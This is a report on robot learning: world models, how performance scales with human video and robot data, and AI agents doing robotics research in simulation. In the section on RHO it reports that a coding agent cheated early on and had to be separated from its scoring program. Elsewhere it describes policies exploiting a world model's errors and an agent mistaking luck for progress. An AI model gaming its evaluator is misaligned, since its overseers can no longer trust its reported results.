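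Gao and colleagues used planning to improve an existing policy for packing fruit into a bag. Five saved versions of the policy each proposed an action, their DreamDojo model predicted a short video of each outcome, and another network estimated which outcome was closest to finishing the current step. Across ten scenes, this raised the success rate by 17 percent over the best single version and nearly doubled it compared with choosing a version at random. The benefit was largest when the versions differed a lot. The method can only choose among the proposed actions, so it depends on at least one version proposing a good one.

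### Practising inside a learned model

A policy can also train inside a world model, as it would in a simulator. *DayDreamer* (2022) tested this on four physical robots without a simulator, using the Dreamer algorithm with the same settings for each. Each robot learned a world model from its own experience, and its policy trained mostly on experience that the model predicted. The survey *World Models* reports that the four-legged robot learned to walk in an hour. Smith and colleagues' robot learned to walk in 20 minutes without a world model, but only after engineers had restricted how far its joints could move.

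DayDreamer's world models covered only situations the robots had been in. A model pretrained on human video could cover many more, but long practice sessions would still be a problem because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If the model adds an error $\varepsilon$ at every step and multiplies the existing error by $L$, the error after $n$ steps is

$$e_n=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}.$$

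With $\varepsilon$ at 1 mm and $L$ at 1.1, a cup's predicted position is off by 11 mm after 8 steps and by more than a metre after 50. Walking robots avoid this buildup of error because their sensors keep correcting them. DreamZero avoids it by replacing its predicted images with real ones after every 1.6 seconds of movement, which is eight images at five per second. A policy trained inside a model has no real images to correct the predictions.

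Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by training a faster version of DreamDojo on its own earlier predictions, so that it learned to continue from imperfect images. It could generate a minute of stable video in real time, but the video could still be inaccurate. Over a minute, the match with what really happened was only 13 to 14 decibels, compared with about 20 for five-second predictions in other tests.

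A policy can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose a robot uses the model to compare 100 ways to grasp a jar, each of which would work half the time. If the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 75 percent. The robot will choose that grasp and still fail half the time. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it changes the policy to favor actions the model overrates.

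When Gao and colleagues ran policies inside DreamDojo, the success rates were often higher than on the real robot, because the model was poor at generating subtle failures. A policy trained there might never learn to avoid a grasp that slips.

More data may fix this only slowly. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) found that as the number of training samples $N$ grew, errors in predicted rewards fell roughly as $N^{-0.96}$, but errors in predicting what would happen next fell as $N^{-0.11}$. At the slower rate, halving the error takes about 550 times as much data. The test used an artificial environment built from small random networks, so the rates may be quite different for robots.

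Failed attempts are an easy source of data for world models. A policy shouldn't imitate a clumsy grasp, but a world model can learn from it what happens when a gripper closes in the wrong place. *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10 percent improvement from including low-quality recordings that engineers would usually throw away. These recordings still have to be collected, because human video contains no examples of a robot's own gripper dropping things.

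### From a thousand hours of video to a million

The largest claim about human video comes from the company Dyna Robotics (2026). It says it pretrained DYNA-2, a world-action model announced in August 2026, on more than a million hours of egocentric video and no robot data. For comparison, Davidson's plan for recording workers would produce about 680,000 hours for each occupation. Dyna says DYNA-2 can adapt to a new robot with a few hours of data, and that 13 minutes of data were enough for a pair of five-fingered hands to learn to twist open a bottle cap. At one customer's site, DYNA-2 passed 87 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the company's previous model. The announcement cites no independent test of these claims.

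According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue, Dyna pretrained the same model on four amounts of video, then trained each version on robot data for 14 tasks. The average scores were 20 percent with 1,000 hours of video, 28 with 10,000, 45 with 100,000 and 53 with a million. The model never managed to turn a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours or less, but succeeded 90 percent of the time with a million. If that was one of the 14 tasks and each task counted equally, it would account for more than 6 points of the 8-point gain between 100,000 and a million hours. The other 13 tasks would have gained very little on average from the extra 900,000 hours.

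Researchers often measure progress by how well a model predicts human hand movements, which is a poor guide to what a robot can do. *Motus2* (2026) reports that this error fell with the number of hours $D$ of video roughly as

$$0.101-0.005\ln D.$$

Going from 2,000 hours to 20,000 therefore reduced it by about 18 percent. According to a formula on the website gmagazine, a thousand times as much video reduces DYNA-2's error by only 12 percent, yet the company's task scores more than doubled. By contrast, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found that more video improved the model's predictions but had no clear effect on how well it planned a robot's movements. The planning test used simple actions, which may not have required better predictions.

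Ma and colleagues pretrained policies on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video, then trained each policy on 50 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. In the same surroundings as the demonstrations, the policies succeeded 87 to 89 percent of the time regardless of the amount of video, compared with 87.9 percent without any. With unfamiliar backgrounds, success rose from 29.2 percent without human video to 49.1 percent with 100 hours and 73.2 percent with 50,000. The video mainly helped the policies cope with changes that the robot demonstrations didn't cover.

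Hour for hour, human video was also better for pretraining than recordings from other robots. With 5,000 hours of each, policies pretrained on human video succeeded 52.3 percent of the time against unfamiliar backgrounds, compared with 45.6 percent for those pretrained on robot recordings. Even 1,000 hours of human video did better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings. This is probably because human video is more varied, since people carry head cameras into far more places than research groups take robots. Every policy was also trained on recordings of the same robot doing the same task, so the comparison doesn't show that human video is better than that kind of data.

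Changing the method had as large an effect as adding more video. The next table shows success rates against unfamiliar backgrounds in the same simulator.

| Human video | Method | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | Predicts actions from the current image | 46.4% |
| 1,000 hours | Predicts the future video first | 58.1% |
| 1,000 hours | Also gives positions relative to the camera | 62.0% |
| 1,000 hours | Also varies colour and lighting in the robot demonstrations | 83–84% |
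| 50,000 hours | As in the third row, without varied colour and lighting | 73.2% |

Ma and colleagues estimate that ten times as much video adds about 16 points for a policy that uses the basic method. Predicting the future video first and using camera positions added the same amount without any new video. Varying the colours in the demonstrations, a routine technique, apparently helped more than 49,000 extra hours of video. That may be because the test mostly changes colours and textures. More video probably still helps when these methods are used. In a harder test that also varied clutter and table height, the final policy with 50,000 hours of video succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent for the best policy with 1,000 hours. However, the final policy also had more cameras and trained for longer.

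Automated researchers could look for improvements like these, because finding them requires only existing recordings and a simulator that scores each attempt.

### How much robot data is still needed

Ma and colleagues also tested the policy pretrained on 50,000 hours of human video on a physical two-armed robot. The four tasks were stacking paper cups, folding a towel, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk, with 50 demonstrations of each. In familiar surroundings, the policy succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent without the human video. When the team changed the tablecloth or the lighting, it succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, while the policy without the human video succeeded in one.

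Ma and colleagues then tried to do without demonstrations of the test tasks. They started from Cosmos 3, an NVIDIA model that handles text, images, video, sound and actions. *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents the model as a source of synthetic data, a starting point for policies and an environment for training them. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* says the model was trained on 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. Ma and colleagues trained it further on 14,618 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot, and gave it an image of the desired result for each task.

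This policy completed 20.0 percent of trials across 20 tasks on a real robot. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised its success rate to 30.5 percent and the number of tasks it completed at least once from 10 to 16. Each condition had 200 trials, so the improvement is probably not due to chance.

In simulation, robot data made a larger difference than human video. Going from 2,005 to 14,618 hours of robot data raised the success rate from 2.8 to 11.5 percent, and adding the human video then raised it to 13.9 percent. Because the team added the human video last, its contribution may look smaller than it would have if they had added it earlier.

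Too much human video may also weaken what the policy learns from robot data. As the team added more video, success at grasping and lifting a block on the real robot fell from 80 to 30 percent. When they made half of every training batch robot data, success rose to 90 percent. The same change raised success on the ten harder tasks from 19 to 27 percent but lowered it on the ten easier ones from 42 to 31 percent, so the best mixture is unclear. Each task had only ten trials, so the figures for single tasks are rough.

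| System | Human or web video | Robot data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DayDreamer* | None | One hour on the robot | Walking on four legs | Learned to walk |
| *V-JEPA 2* | Over 1 million hours | Under 62 hours | Grasping and moving objects, with subgoals supplied | Worked in new environments |
| Gao and colleagues | 44,711 hours | Recordings of the target robot | Packing fruit, with planning | 17% better than the best single policy |
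| Ye and colleagues | Web video | About 500 hours | Ten unfamiliar tasks | 39.5% average progress |
| Dyna Robotics | 1 million hours | Training on the target robot | 14 tasks | 53% (company's figure) |
| Ma and colleagues, human video only | 50,000 hours | 50 demonstrations per task | Four tasks in changed surroundings | 67.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, human and robot data | 45,938 hours | 14,618 hours | 20 tasks without demonstrations | 30.5% |

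The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but all the systems used some robot data. DYNA-2 comes closest to an exception. According to topicqueue, Dyna also tested it on 39 tasks before giving it any robot data, and its scores improved with more video. Ma and colleagues say the model was predicting a robot's actions in those tests, which is easier than completing a task. In their view, a model trained only on data from people cannot control a robot directly, because that data doesn't show the robot's body or how it responds to commands.

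So far the evidence fits Levine's claim that surrogate data supplements real experience without replacing it. It also supports Jang's claim that the amount of real data needed can be small. If 50 demonstrations take two minutes each, a company could record enough for 1,000 tasks in about 1,700 hours, or 17 hours with 100 robots. For tasks like folding towels and tidying desks, robot data would then be needed only for adaptation, and collecting it would cause little delay. But a policy that fails one time in eight still isn't ready for customers, and the last improvements in reliability may need much more practice on the robot.

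Video has helped less with tasks that require precision. In Ma and colleagues' tests without demonstrations, the robot never plugged a cable into a power strip, with or without human video. It also never opened a drawer and put something inside, which requires less precision but several steps. DYNA-2's success with the lockbox key suggests that enough video, followed by training on the robot, might overcome the problem with precision. This result would be strong evidence if another group reproduced it, especially because turning a key depends partly on forces that a camera doesn't record.

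## How robot skill grows with the amount of real data

Even the policies that learned most from human video needed some recordings that included a robot's own actions. Such recordings were very scarce when Goldberg made his estimate in 2025. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data, or 8,760 hours. By that November, the robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours of real-world object handling, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Most of the growth has come from handheld grippers and other devices that people use without a robot. Companies can now measure how much a policy improves as this kind of data grows.

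### Scaling laws and what they measure

In many kinds of machine learning, a model's error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data:

$$E = A D^{-\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, $A$ sets the overall size of the error and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls. This is called a scaling law. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, doubling the data removes 19 percent of the error, and halving the error takes about ten times as much data.

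In robotics, the error is usually a prediction error. Researchers set aside some recordings, show the policy the camera images from them, and measure how far its chosen actions are from the demonstrator's. This test doesn't need a robot, but it can be misleading. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares two ways of training a policy to pour from a bottle. Adjusting only a small set of added parameters gave an error of 0.0049, compared with 0.006 for adjusting the whole network. On the real robot, however, the policy with the lower error scored 0.72 out of 1, while the other scored 0.90.

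One likely reason is that the error is an average over every moment of a recording, while a grasp can fail because of one bad moment. The test also uses only images from competent demonstrations, so it doesn't show what the policy would do after its own mistakes. And a policy that reaches around a cup on the left scores poorly if the demonstrator went right. Generalist found that some models with high prediction error may be better starting points for reinforcement learning, because they retain several ways of doing a task.

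### More places or more repetitions

The 2024 experiments, led by researchers at Tsinghua University, are useful because the team ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots instead of relying on prediction error. People used handheld grippers to record two tasks, pouring from a bottle and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in 32 places with a different set of objects in each. The team trained policies on different portions of the recordings and tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers graded each step without knowing which policy they were watching.

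The number of places mattered much more than the number of demonstrations. This table compares policies that learned from about 450 demonstrations each:

| Source of the demonstrations | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 places | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 32 places | 0.77 | 0.85 |

In another test, the team used the same 16 places and 64 sets of objects throughout and varied only the number of demonstrations. The pouring score was 0.76 with 200 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400, so 32 times as much data brought no improvement. A dataset's size in hours is therefore a poor measure of its value unless the recordings are varied.

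For two other tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies that succeeded 87.5 and 90 percent of the time in new places. But each policy could do only one task, and perfecting it would take much more data. On the mouse task, the gap between the policy's score and a perfect score shrank by about 38 percent with each doubling of the number of places. From this, the team predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, 37 times as many as it had used. At 50 demonstrations per place, that is about 60,000 demonstrations for putting a mouse on a pad. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the data from a line fitted to six points, so the true number could be quite different.

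### Xiaomi's 100,000 hours

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) applies the same approach to many tasks at once. The electronics company Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings in homes, shops, offices and factories. An AI model took about two weeks to describe what changed in each short segment. The policy first learned to predict the gripper's movements from the images and descriptions. It then trained on about 10,000 hours of other recordings, including more than 7,200 hours from Xiaomi's own robots, to learn to control robot bodies and follow ordinary instructions.

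The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that success in unfamiliar surroundings rose from about 25 to 75 percent as the amount of data grew. Xiaomi ran this comparison on about 20,000 hours of data, not 100,000, because its computing power was limited. The lowest figure is for a policy trained on robot data but no gripper recordings.

| Hours of gripper recordings | Success in unfamiliar homes |
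|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, and the next 17,500 hours raised it by another 22. The four tasks, which included putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, were in the robot training data, but the homes and objects were new. Using a larger model also helped, though less. The success rate was 61 percent with the smallest of three models, 75 percent with the middle one and 79 percent with the largest.

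The failure rate fell from 47 to 25 percent as the gripper data grew eightfold, which corresponds to an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.30. If that trend continued, success would reach about 85 percent with 100,000 hours of data, 95 percent with 4 million hours and 99 percent with 800 million hours. The last figure is close to Goldberg's 876 million hours only by coincidence. Reaching 99 percent would take about 200 million hours with an exponent of 0.35, and nearly 8 billion with 0.25. Three measurements on four tasks are too few to show which exponent is right.

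The curve suggests that the last few percentage points of reliability require a great deal of data if a robot must work anywhere without practising first. Some practice considerably reduces the amount needed. Xiaomi also trained its policy on four new tasks, including loading a washing machine and refilling a printer, with less than ten hours of data per task on average. The policy succeeded in 75 percent of trials, compared with 40 percent for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 with the same task data.

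### Generalist's results after an hour of robot data

Generalist has published the most striking results for robots that can practise a task first. It pretrained its April 2026 model, GEN-1, without any robot data, using more than half a million hours of human activity recorded with wearable devices. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports 99 percent success on several tasks after the model trained on about one hour of robot data for each.

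| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (2025) | GEN-1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist reported these figures itself for tasks that went well, and it acknowledges that other tasks didn't reach 99 percent. The figures don't contradict the Xiaomi curve, since it is easier for a robot to repeat one task it has trained for than to tidy a stranger's home.

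Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes an August 2026 test of the company's next model on ten tasks, such as opening zips and jars. Given a single demonstration of a task as input, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded 59 percent of the time without any further training. After a very brief round of training on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded 83 percent of the time.

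This is a small version of the in-context learning that Davidson hopes will let AI learn whole jobs. The model's input holds only 30 seconds, and 20 hours of practice would be 2,400 times as long. The tasks may also not have been entirely new to the model. Generalist chose them without regard to what was in the pretraining data, and it compares the brief training to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. The Decoder notes that critics also questioned whether Physical Intelligence's π0.7 was generalising or recalling similar training examples.

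### Learning on the job

A policy that copies demonstrations has little reason to become faster or more reliable than the demonstrator. Practice can take it further. Physical Intelligence's *$\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$* (2025) compares this to learning to assemble boxes, where instruction and coaching help but a person also has to practise. The company's method, which *$\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$* (2025) sets out in detail, repeats three steps:

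1. The robot does the task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and they sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how well an attempt will turn out from any point in it.
3. The policy trains on the recordings again, with an added label that shows whether each action improved the prospects.

Suppose the value function estimates that a half-folded box has a 60 percent chance of success. If the robot's next movement raises the estimate to 80 percent, the movement is labeled good, and if it bends the cardboard and lowers the estimate to 30 percent, it is labeled bad. The policy learns from both kinds of movement, and engineers then prompt it to produce good ones.

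Generalist says that GEN-1 also learned from experience, and that this helped it work faster than its demonstrators. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with roughly 34 for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0 on identical boxes. Generalist reports that π*0.6 took about as long as π0 on a similar box, so learning from experience doesn't guarantee speed. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) addresses precise tasks, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw, which are hard to learn from demonstrations alone.

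Data from customers' robots can help too. Weave, a company with robots in regular use, tested Physical Intelligence's models with and without Weave's data in the pretraining mixture. Physical Intelligence reports that including the data reduced missed grasps by 42 percent and human interventions by 50 percent. Another partner, Ultra, had a robot pack real orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that is a share of working time, a person would have controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

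Levine told Heater that some repetitive jobs have little value for training the model after a few hours. The most useful jobs are ones the robot can do fairly well but still fails at in varied ways. His example is a robot that dropped a clean plate, picked it up off the floor and put it away without washing it again. His company has practised with a robot that builds boxes at a chocolate factory and another that makes coffee in its office, but he describes these as experiments rather than serious commercial efforts.

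### Trading data for better algorithms

If a new algorithm needs $k$ times less data to reach the same error, then using it is worth the same as collecting $k$ times as much data. The scaling law becomes

$$E = A(kD)^{-\alpha}.$$

Goldberg's 876 million hours is 8,760 times Xiaomi's 100,000, or about 13 doublings. Each doubling can come from more data or from a better algorithm. If companies doubled their data every year and researchers also halved the data needed every year, closing the gap would take about six and a half years.

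Nobody knows how fast robot-learning algorithms are improving, so the next table uses the rate for Atari games, where the amount of data needed halved every 10 to 18 months. It assumes that all the doublings come from better algorithms. The second row uses a target one-thousandth the size of Goldberg's.

| Target | Factor needed | Doublings | Time at the Atari pace | Time at ten times that pace |
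|---|---|---|---|---|
| 876 million hours | 8,760 | 13.1 | 11 to 20 years | 13 to 24 months |
| 876,000 hours | 8.76 | 3.1 | 2.6 to 4.7 years | 3 to 6 months |

The choice of data target matters about as much as the speed of research. If 876,000 hours were enough, automated researchers would hardly be necessary. Generalist already had half a million hours in April 2026, and at its 2025 rate of 10,000 hours a week it could collect the rest in about nine months. At the same rate, collecting 876 million hours would take nearly 1,700 years.

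A better algorithm might also raise the exponent, which could help far more. On the Xiaomi curve, going from 75 to 99 percent success takes about 40,000 times as much data. If the exponent doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, it would take only about 200 times as much. But an algorithm that learned twice as much from each hour of data would still gain little from the 6,400th pouring demonstration in the same 16 places.

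None of the measurements that appear to show robots needing less data over time is a sound measure of better algorithms. The closest is Generalist's statement that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data, five months later. At that rate, the data needed would halve every month and a half. But Generalist had also nearly doubled the pretraining data and increased computing power, and "some tests" may mean those with the best results. One hour of robot data is also a misleading total, because the model had already trained on about five times as many hours as a 17-year-old has been awake.

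*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* gives a cleaner comparison because the robot recordings stayed the same. A pouring policy scored 0.03 when its vision network started from random numbers and 0.90 when the network had been pretrained on images. Software can therefore get much more out of a fixed amount of robot data, but this improvement came from the added image data as well as from a better method. Replacing the smallest pretrained vision network with the largest raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90. By the pouring task's scaling law, achieving the same gain with more robot data would require recordings from roughly eight times as many places.

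A sound test would train an old method and a new one on the same recordings, including the pretraining data, then measure how much extra data the old method needed to match the new one on the same robot.

### How fast a fleet could collect data

Robots at work could eventually collect data much faster than people with grippers. The next table shows how long fleets of different sizes would take if each robot recorded 16 hours a day, every day of the year, and all the data were kept.

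| Robots | 876 million hours | The same, with a tenfold better algorithm | 876,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 years | 150 years | 18 months |
| 10,000 | 15 years | 18 months | 5.5 days |
| 1 million | 55 days | 5.5 days | Under 2 hours |

Today's fleets of robots that learn general skills are probably closer to the first row. In May 2026 Heater said that Weave had 15 employees and had deployed more robots than that, and that most humanoid pilot projects probably had fewer than ten robots. People are still the faster source of data, since it would take about 90 robots on this schedule to record Generalist's 10,000 hours a week.

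Levine said that with a million robots in service, the problem would be deciding how much of their data to throw out. That share could change the timetable a great deal. If only one hour in a hundred added anything new, a million robots would need 15 years to collect 876 million useful hours, as long as 10,000 robots would need if every hour were useful. Automated researchers could help sort the recordings, but companies would still have to put robots in many different places.

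Levine expects companies to expand their data in stages, increasing it by perhaps a factor of ten, finding out what the larger dataset makes possible, and then doing the research needed for the next increase. Going straight to the largest robot fleet could waste years of recording, because a better method might need a different kind of data, as Physical Intelligence found when spoken instructions began to improve its robots.

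## AI agents as robotics researchers in simulation

Levine expects research to alternate with data collection, and AI agents can already do some of that research. An agent is a language model with tools such as a code editor and a command line. Agents mostly work in simulators, where they can start a training run, read the result and start another without anyone resetting a robot. So far they have improved reward functions, training settings, demonstrations and control programs, but Davidson's argument depends on them finding an algorithm that learns from far less data.

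### Writing rewards with a language model

Tuning the reward took the most skill in training walking robots, and it was one of the first jobs that researchers gave to a language model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of the simulated environment, without its reward. Their system then repeated four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
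2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each one.
3. A program scores each policy on the task and records how every term of the reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function with these statistics, and writes 16 new versions.

Each search lasted five rounds, and the team ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 reward functions. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and the reward included the term $\exp(-20d)$, where $d$ measures how far the object is from that orientation. GPT-4 changed the 20 to 30, so that the reward dropped faster as the error grew. It also rewrote the term for the distance between fingertips and object, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The statistics helped it choose such edits. When GPT-4 received only the task scores, its average result on one group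 of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by expert researchers on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. The comparison favoured the experts in one way, because the team kept training settings that others had tuned for the human rewards. But the experts may have tried far fewer than 400 versions. In a survey the team cites, 89 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said their own rewards were suboptimal.

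Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which the team says nobody had done before. People still chose the training sequence, in which the hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then to spin it. A policy that skipped the first stage couldn't complete a single spin.

### From simulated rewards to physical robots

A reward that works in simulation can fail completely on a physical robot. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) report that a real robot dog did not walk at all when running a policy trained with a plain Eureka reward. A simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, and nothing in Eureka prompted GPT-4 to write rewards that prevent this.

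DrEureka adds an instruction to make the reward safe. It then changes one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction, to find the range in which the first policy still works. GPT-4 uses these ranges to choose which properties to randomise and by how much, and produces 16 designs. Without the ranges, 15 of the 16 policies produced jerky, dangerous movements, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-off.

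The team tested all 16 designs on physical robots and compared them with designs that other researchers had made by hand.

| Physical test | Human design | DrEureka, average | DrEureka, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog's speed (target 2 m/s) | 1.32 m/s | 1.66 m/s | 1.83 m/s |
| Turns of a cube in a robot hand in 20 seconds | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The average is the fairer comparison, because the team could identify the best policy only by trying them all on the robot. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube further but dropped it sooner. The human design for the robot dog covered a range of speeds, which may have disadvantaged it in a test at one speed.

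DrEureka also produced a policy for a task with no existing design, walking on top of a yoga ball. The simulator couldn't model the soft ball accurately, yet the physical robot stayed on it for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person in case it fell. GPT-4 did design work that normally takes a specialist days, but people still had to run the physical tests.

### Agents that choose the experiments

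In Eureka, people fixed the procedure in advance and GPT-4 only wrote rewards. In three later studies, agents also decided what to try next. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) covers walking, *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers navigation between obstacles, and *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) covers object handling. All three studies were done only in simulation.

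| | Khandelwal and Gupta | Zhang and colleagues | Yu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Make a four-legged robot follow speed commands on rough ground | Guide a four-legged robot to a goal between obstacles | Improve a robot arm's policy on ten tasks |
| Experiments | More than 70 | 79, in two versions of the study | 27 rounds |
| Human role | Chose the broad topic of each phase | Wrote the rules and, in one version, supplied research preferences | Set the target and stopped the run |
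| Best trained policy | Velocity error of 0.263 | Score of 90.96 out of 100 | 56.5% success |
| Comparison | Error of 0.38 early in the study | 85.83 for the best starting policy | 55% for the starting policy |

None of the studies pitted the agents against human researchers with the same time and computers.

Khandelwal and Gupta used Anthropic's Claude, which edited the code, ran it on four graphics processors and stopped runs that hung. Its most useful work was finding out why the simulator kept freezing. After ruling out several other causes, Claude traced the problem to terrain with boxes and stairs. It then switched to smoother terrain, copied four reward terms from openly available code and tuned their weights.

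The overall improvement is hard to interpret because the robot no longer had to climb stairs after the change of ground. On the smoother ground, the velocity error fell only 9 percent, from 0.29 in the eighth of the study's fourteen rounds to 0.263 in the twelfth. The total reward is an even less reliable measure of progress. One later run earned the highest reward of the study, 174.1, because Claude had increased the weights on some reward terms, but it followed speed commands less accurately than the best run.

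Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from endlessly making small changes to whichever policy scored highest. Before each experiment, an agent had to record a prediction and the result that would refute it, and it could not edit either afterwards. The team ran the study twice, once with agents that consulted a program storing one researcher's views about which questions are worth asking, and once with agents that had only the written rules.

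In both versions, the agents refuted about three-quarters of their own predictions. The best trained policy came from the version without the researcher's views. After two failed experiments, the agents in that version examined the demonstrations, which a path-planning program had generated, and found that the planner never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded steps. They gave the planner the ability to sidestep and brake, generated new demonstrations and retrained the same network. The score for that kind of policy rose from 78.72 to 90.96. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested never changed their approach in this way, but they were working on open-ended questions, and this problem was much narrower.

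The researcher's views broadened the search without raising the scores of trained policies. Only the agents that consulted these views tried to correct a policy's commands while the robot was moving. A collision-avoidance filter raised one policy's score from 87.54 to 92.43, but the team chose the best of five filter settings on the same tests that produced the score. Without the shared record of views, agents working on seven lines of research each rediscovered the planner's fault before one fixed it. However, a different person supervised each version, so some of these differences may come from the supervisors.

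Yu's study shows how easily an automated researcher can mistake luck for progress. The agent started with a policy that succeeded 55 percent of the time and aimed for more than 70 percent. In an early round, it merged several trained networks, and the merged policy succeeded in 63 of 100 trials. Nothing the agent tried afterwards did better. When the loop tested the merged policy repeatedly, for 1,200 trials in total, the success rate was only 56.5 percent.

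The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 5 percentage points for a 56.5 percent policy and 100 trials. If an agent tests 27 equally good policies this way, the best score will on average be about two standard errors, or 10 points, too high. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 2,500 trials per policy. A simulator can supply them, but only if the agent spends its computing time on checking old results instead of trying new ideas.

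Stricter rules for accepting a result did not make the agent better at choosing policies. Yu tested several selection methods on eight saved versions of another policy, using some tasks for selection and others for the final test. The last version had a 60.0 percent success rate on the final test, while the versions chosen by the strictest automated rule averaged 50.0 percent. The strict rule almost never replaced a policy with one that was no better, but it missed real improvements. The comparison used only one training run, in which the last version happened to be the best.

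### Controlling a robot by writing code

A general-purpose model can also control a robot without anyone training a policy for the task. To lift a red cube, for example, the model writes a program that calls an image-recognition tool to find the cube, uses a depth camera to calculate its position, calls another tool for the joint angles, moves the arm and closes the gripper. This is close to the conventional engineering that Goldberg recommends, with a language model in place of the engineer. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which Goldberg co-wrote, is the main test of this approach.

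One study gave 12 AI models seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms. Seven of the study's researchers wrote programs for the same tasks with the same tools, and their programs succeeded 88.5 percent of the time on average. No model matched that when it had to write a program in one attempt, though the comparison favored the people, who could test and debug their programs first. The models did better with ready-made commands for larger steps, so some earlier successes with model-written robot programs probably depended heavily on the people who wrote the commands.

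Fu and colleagues then built an agent, CaP-Agent0, that can check the results of its program and revise it. A second model describes changes in the scene in words, because the model that writes the code did worse when it was shown the camera images directly. The agent also combines several draft programs and reuses nine functions from earlier successful programs. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

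The agent did much worse on 30 other simulated tasks in which the researchers swapped the positions of objects or changed the instruction. The next table compares the agent with Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a policy trained on demonstrations of the original tasks.

| Change to the task | CaP-Agent0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped | 20% | 25% |
| Different instruction | 16% | 1% |

Writing code helped most when the robot had to do something the demonstrations didn't show. Both success rates are still far too low for practical use. In tests with a simulated mobile robot, programs often failed because the robot moved too close to see the object or knocked over the can it was supposed to pick up. CaP-Agent0 could recover from some of these failures by moving back or choosing another grasp. Stronger versions of the tested models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have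 since come out.

Programs can also transfer well from simulation to physical robots, because they call the same tools in both. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to make a small language model better at writing robot programs. On a physical arm, the model's success rate rose from 24 to 84 percent at lifting a cube and from 12 to 76 percent at stacking cubes. Human-written programs succeeded 92 percent of the time at lifting and 84 percent at stacking. Each figure comes from 25 trials.

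CaP-Agent0 can make as many as 66 calls to language models during one attempt, which is too slow for many jobs. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) does this work in advance. A coding agent repeatedly edits a complete control program and tries it in the simulator. The system keeps every version that does best on at least one test case, so it doesn't discard a promising idea that does poorly on others. The final program then runs without further changes.

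On the seven original tasks, this program succeeded 70.0 percent of the time, about the same as CaP-Agent0's 68.3 percent. On the changed tasks it reached 45.0 percent, compared with an average of 18 percent for CaP-Agent0 and 13 percent for π0.5. But RHO's agent had practised in that simulator, while CaP-Agent0 had not. In early attempts, the coding agent also cheated, and Elmaaroufi and colleagues had to separate it from the program that scored its work.

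This route avoids the shortage of robot data for tasks that consist of finding, grasping and placing objects. The programs still depend on tools such as image-recognition models, which needed plenty of training data. No ready-made tool exists for folding a shirt or feeling whether a connector has clicked into place, so someone would have to train a policy or write a much better program for those tasks.

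### What the agents have discovered

Most of these achievements are improvements to known methods or new combinations of them.

| Kind of discovery | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tuning a known method | Rewards in *Eureka*, rewards and physics ranges in *DrEureka*, reward weights in Khandelwal and Gupta's study |
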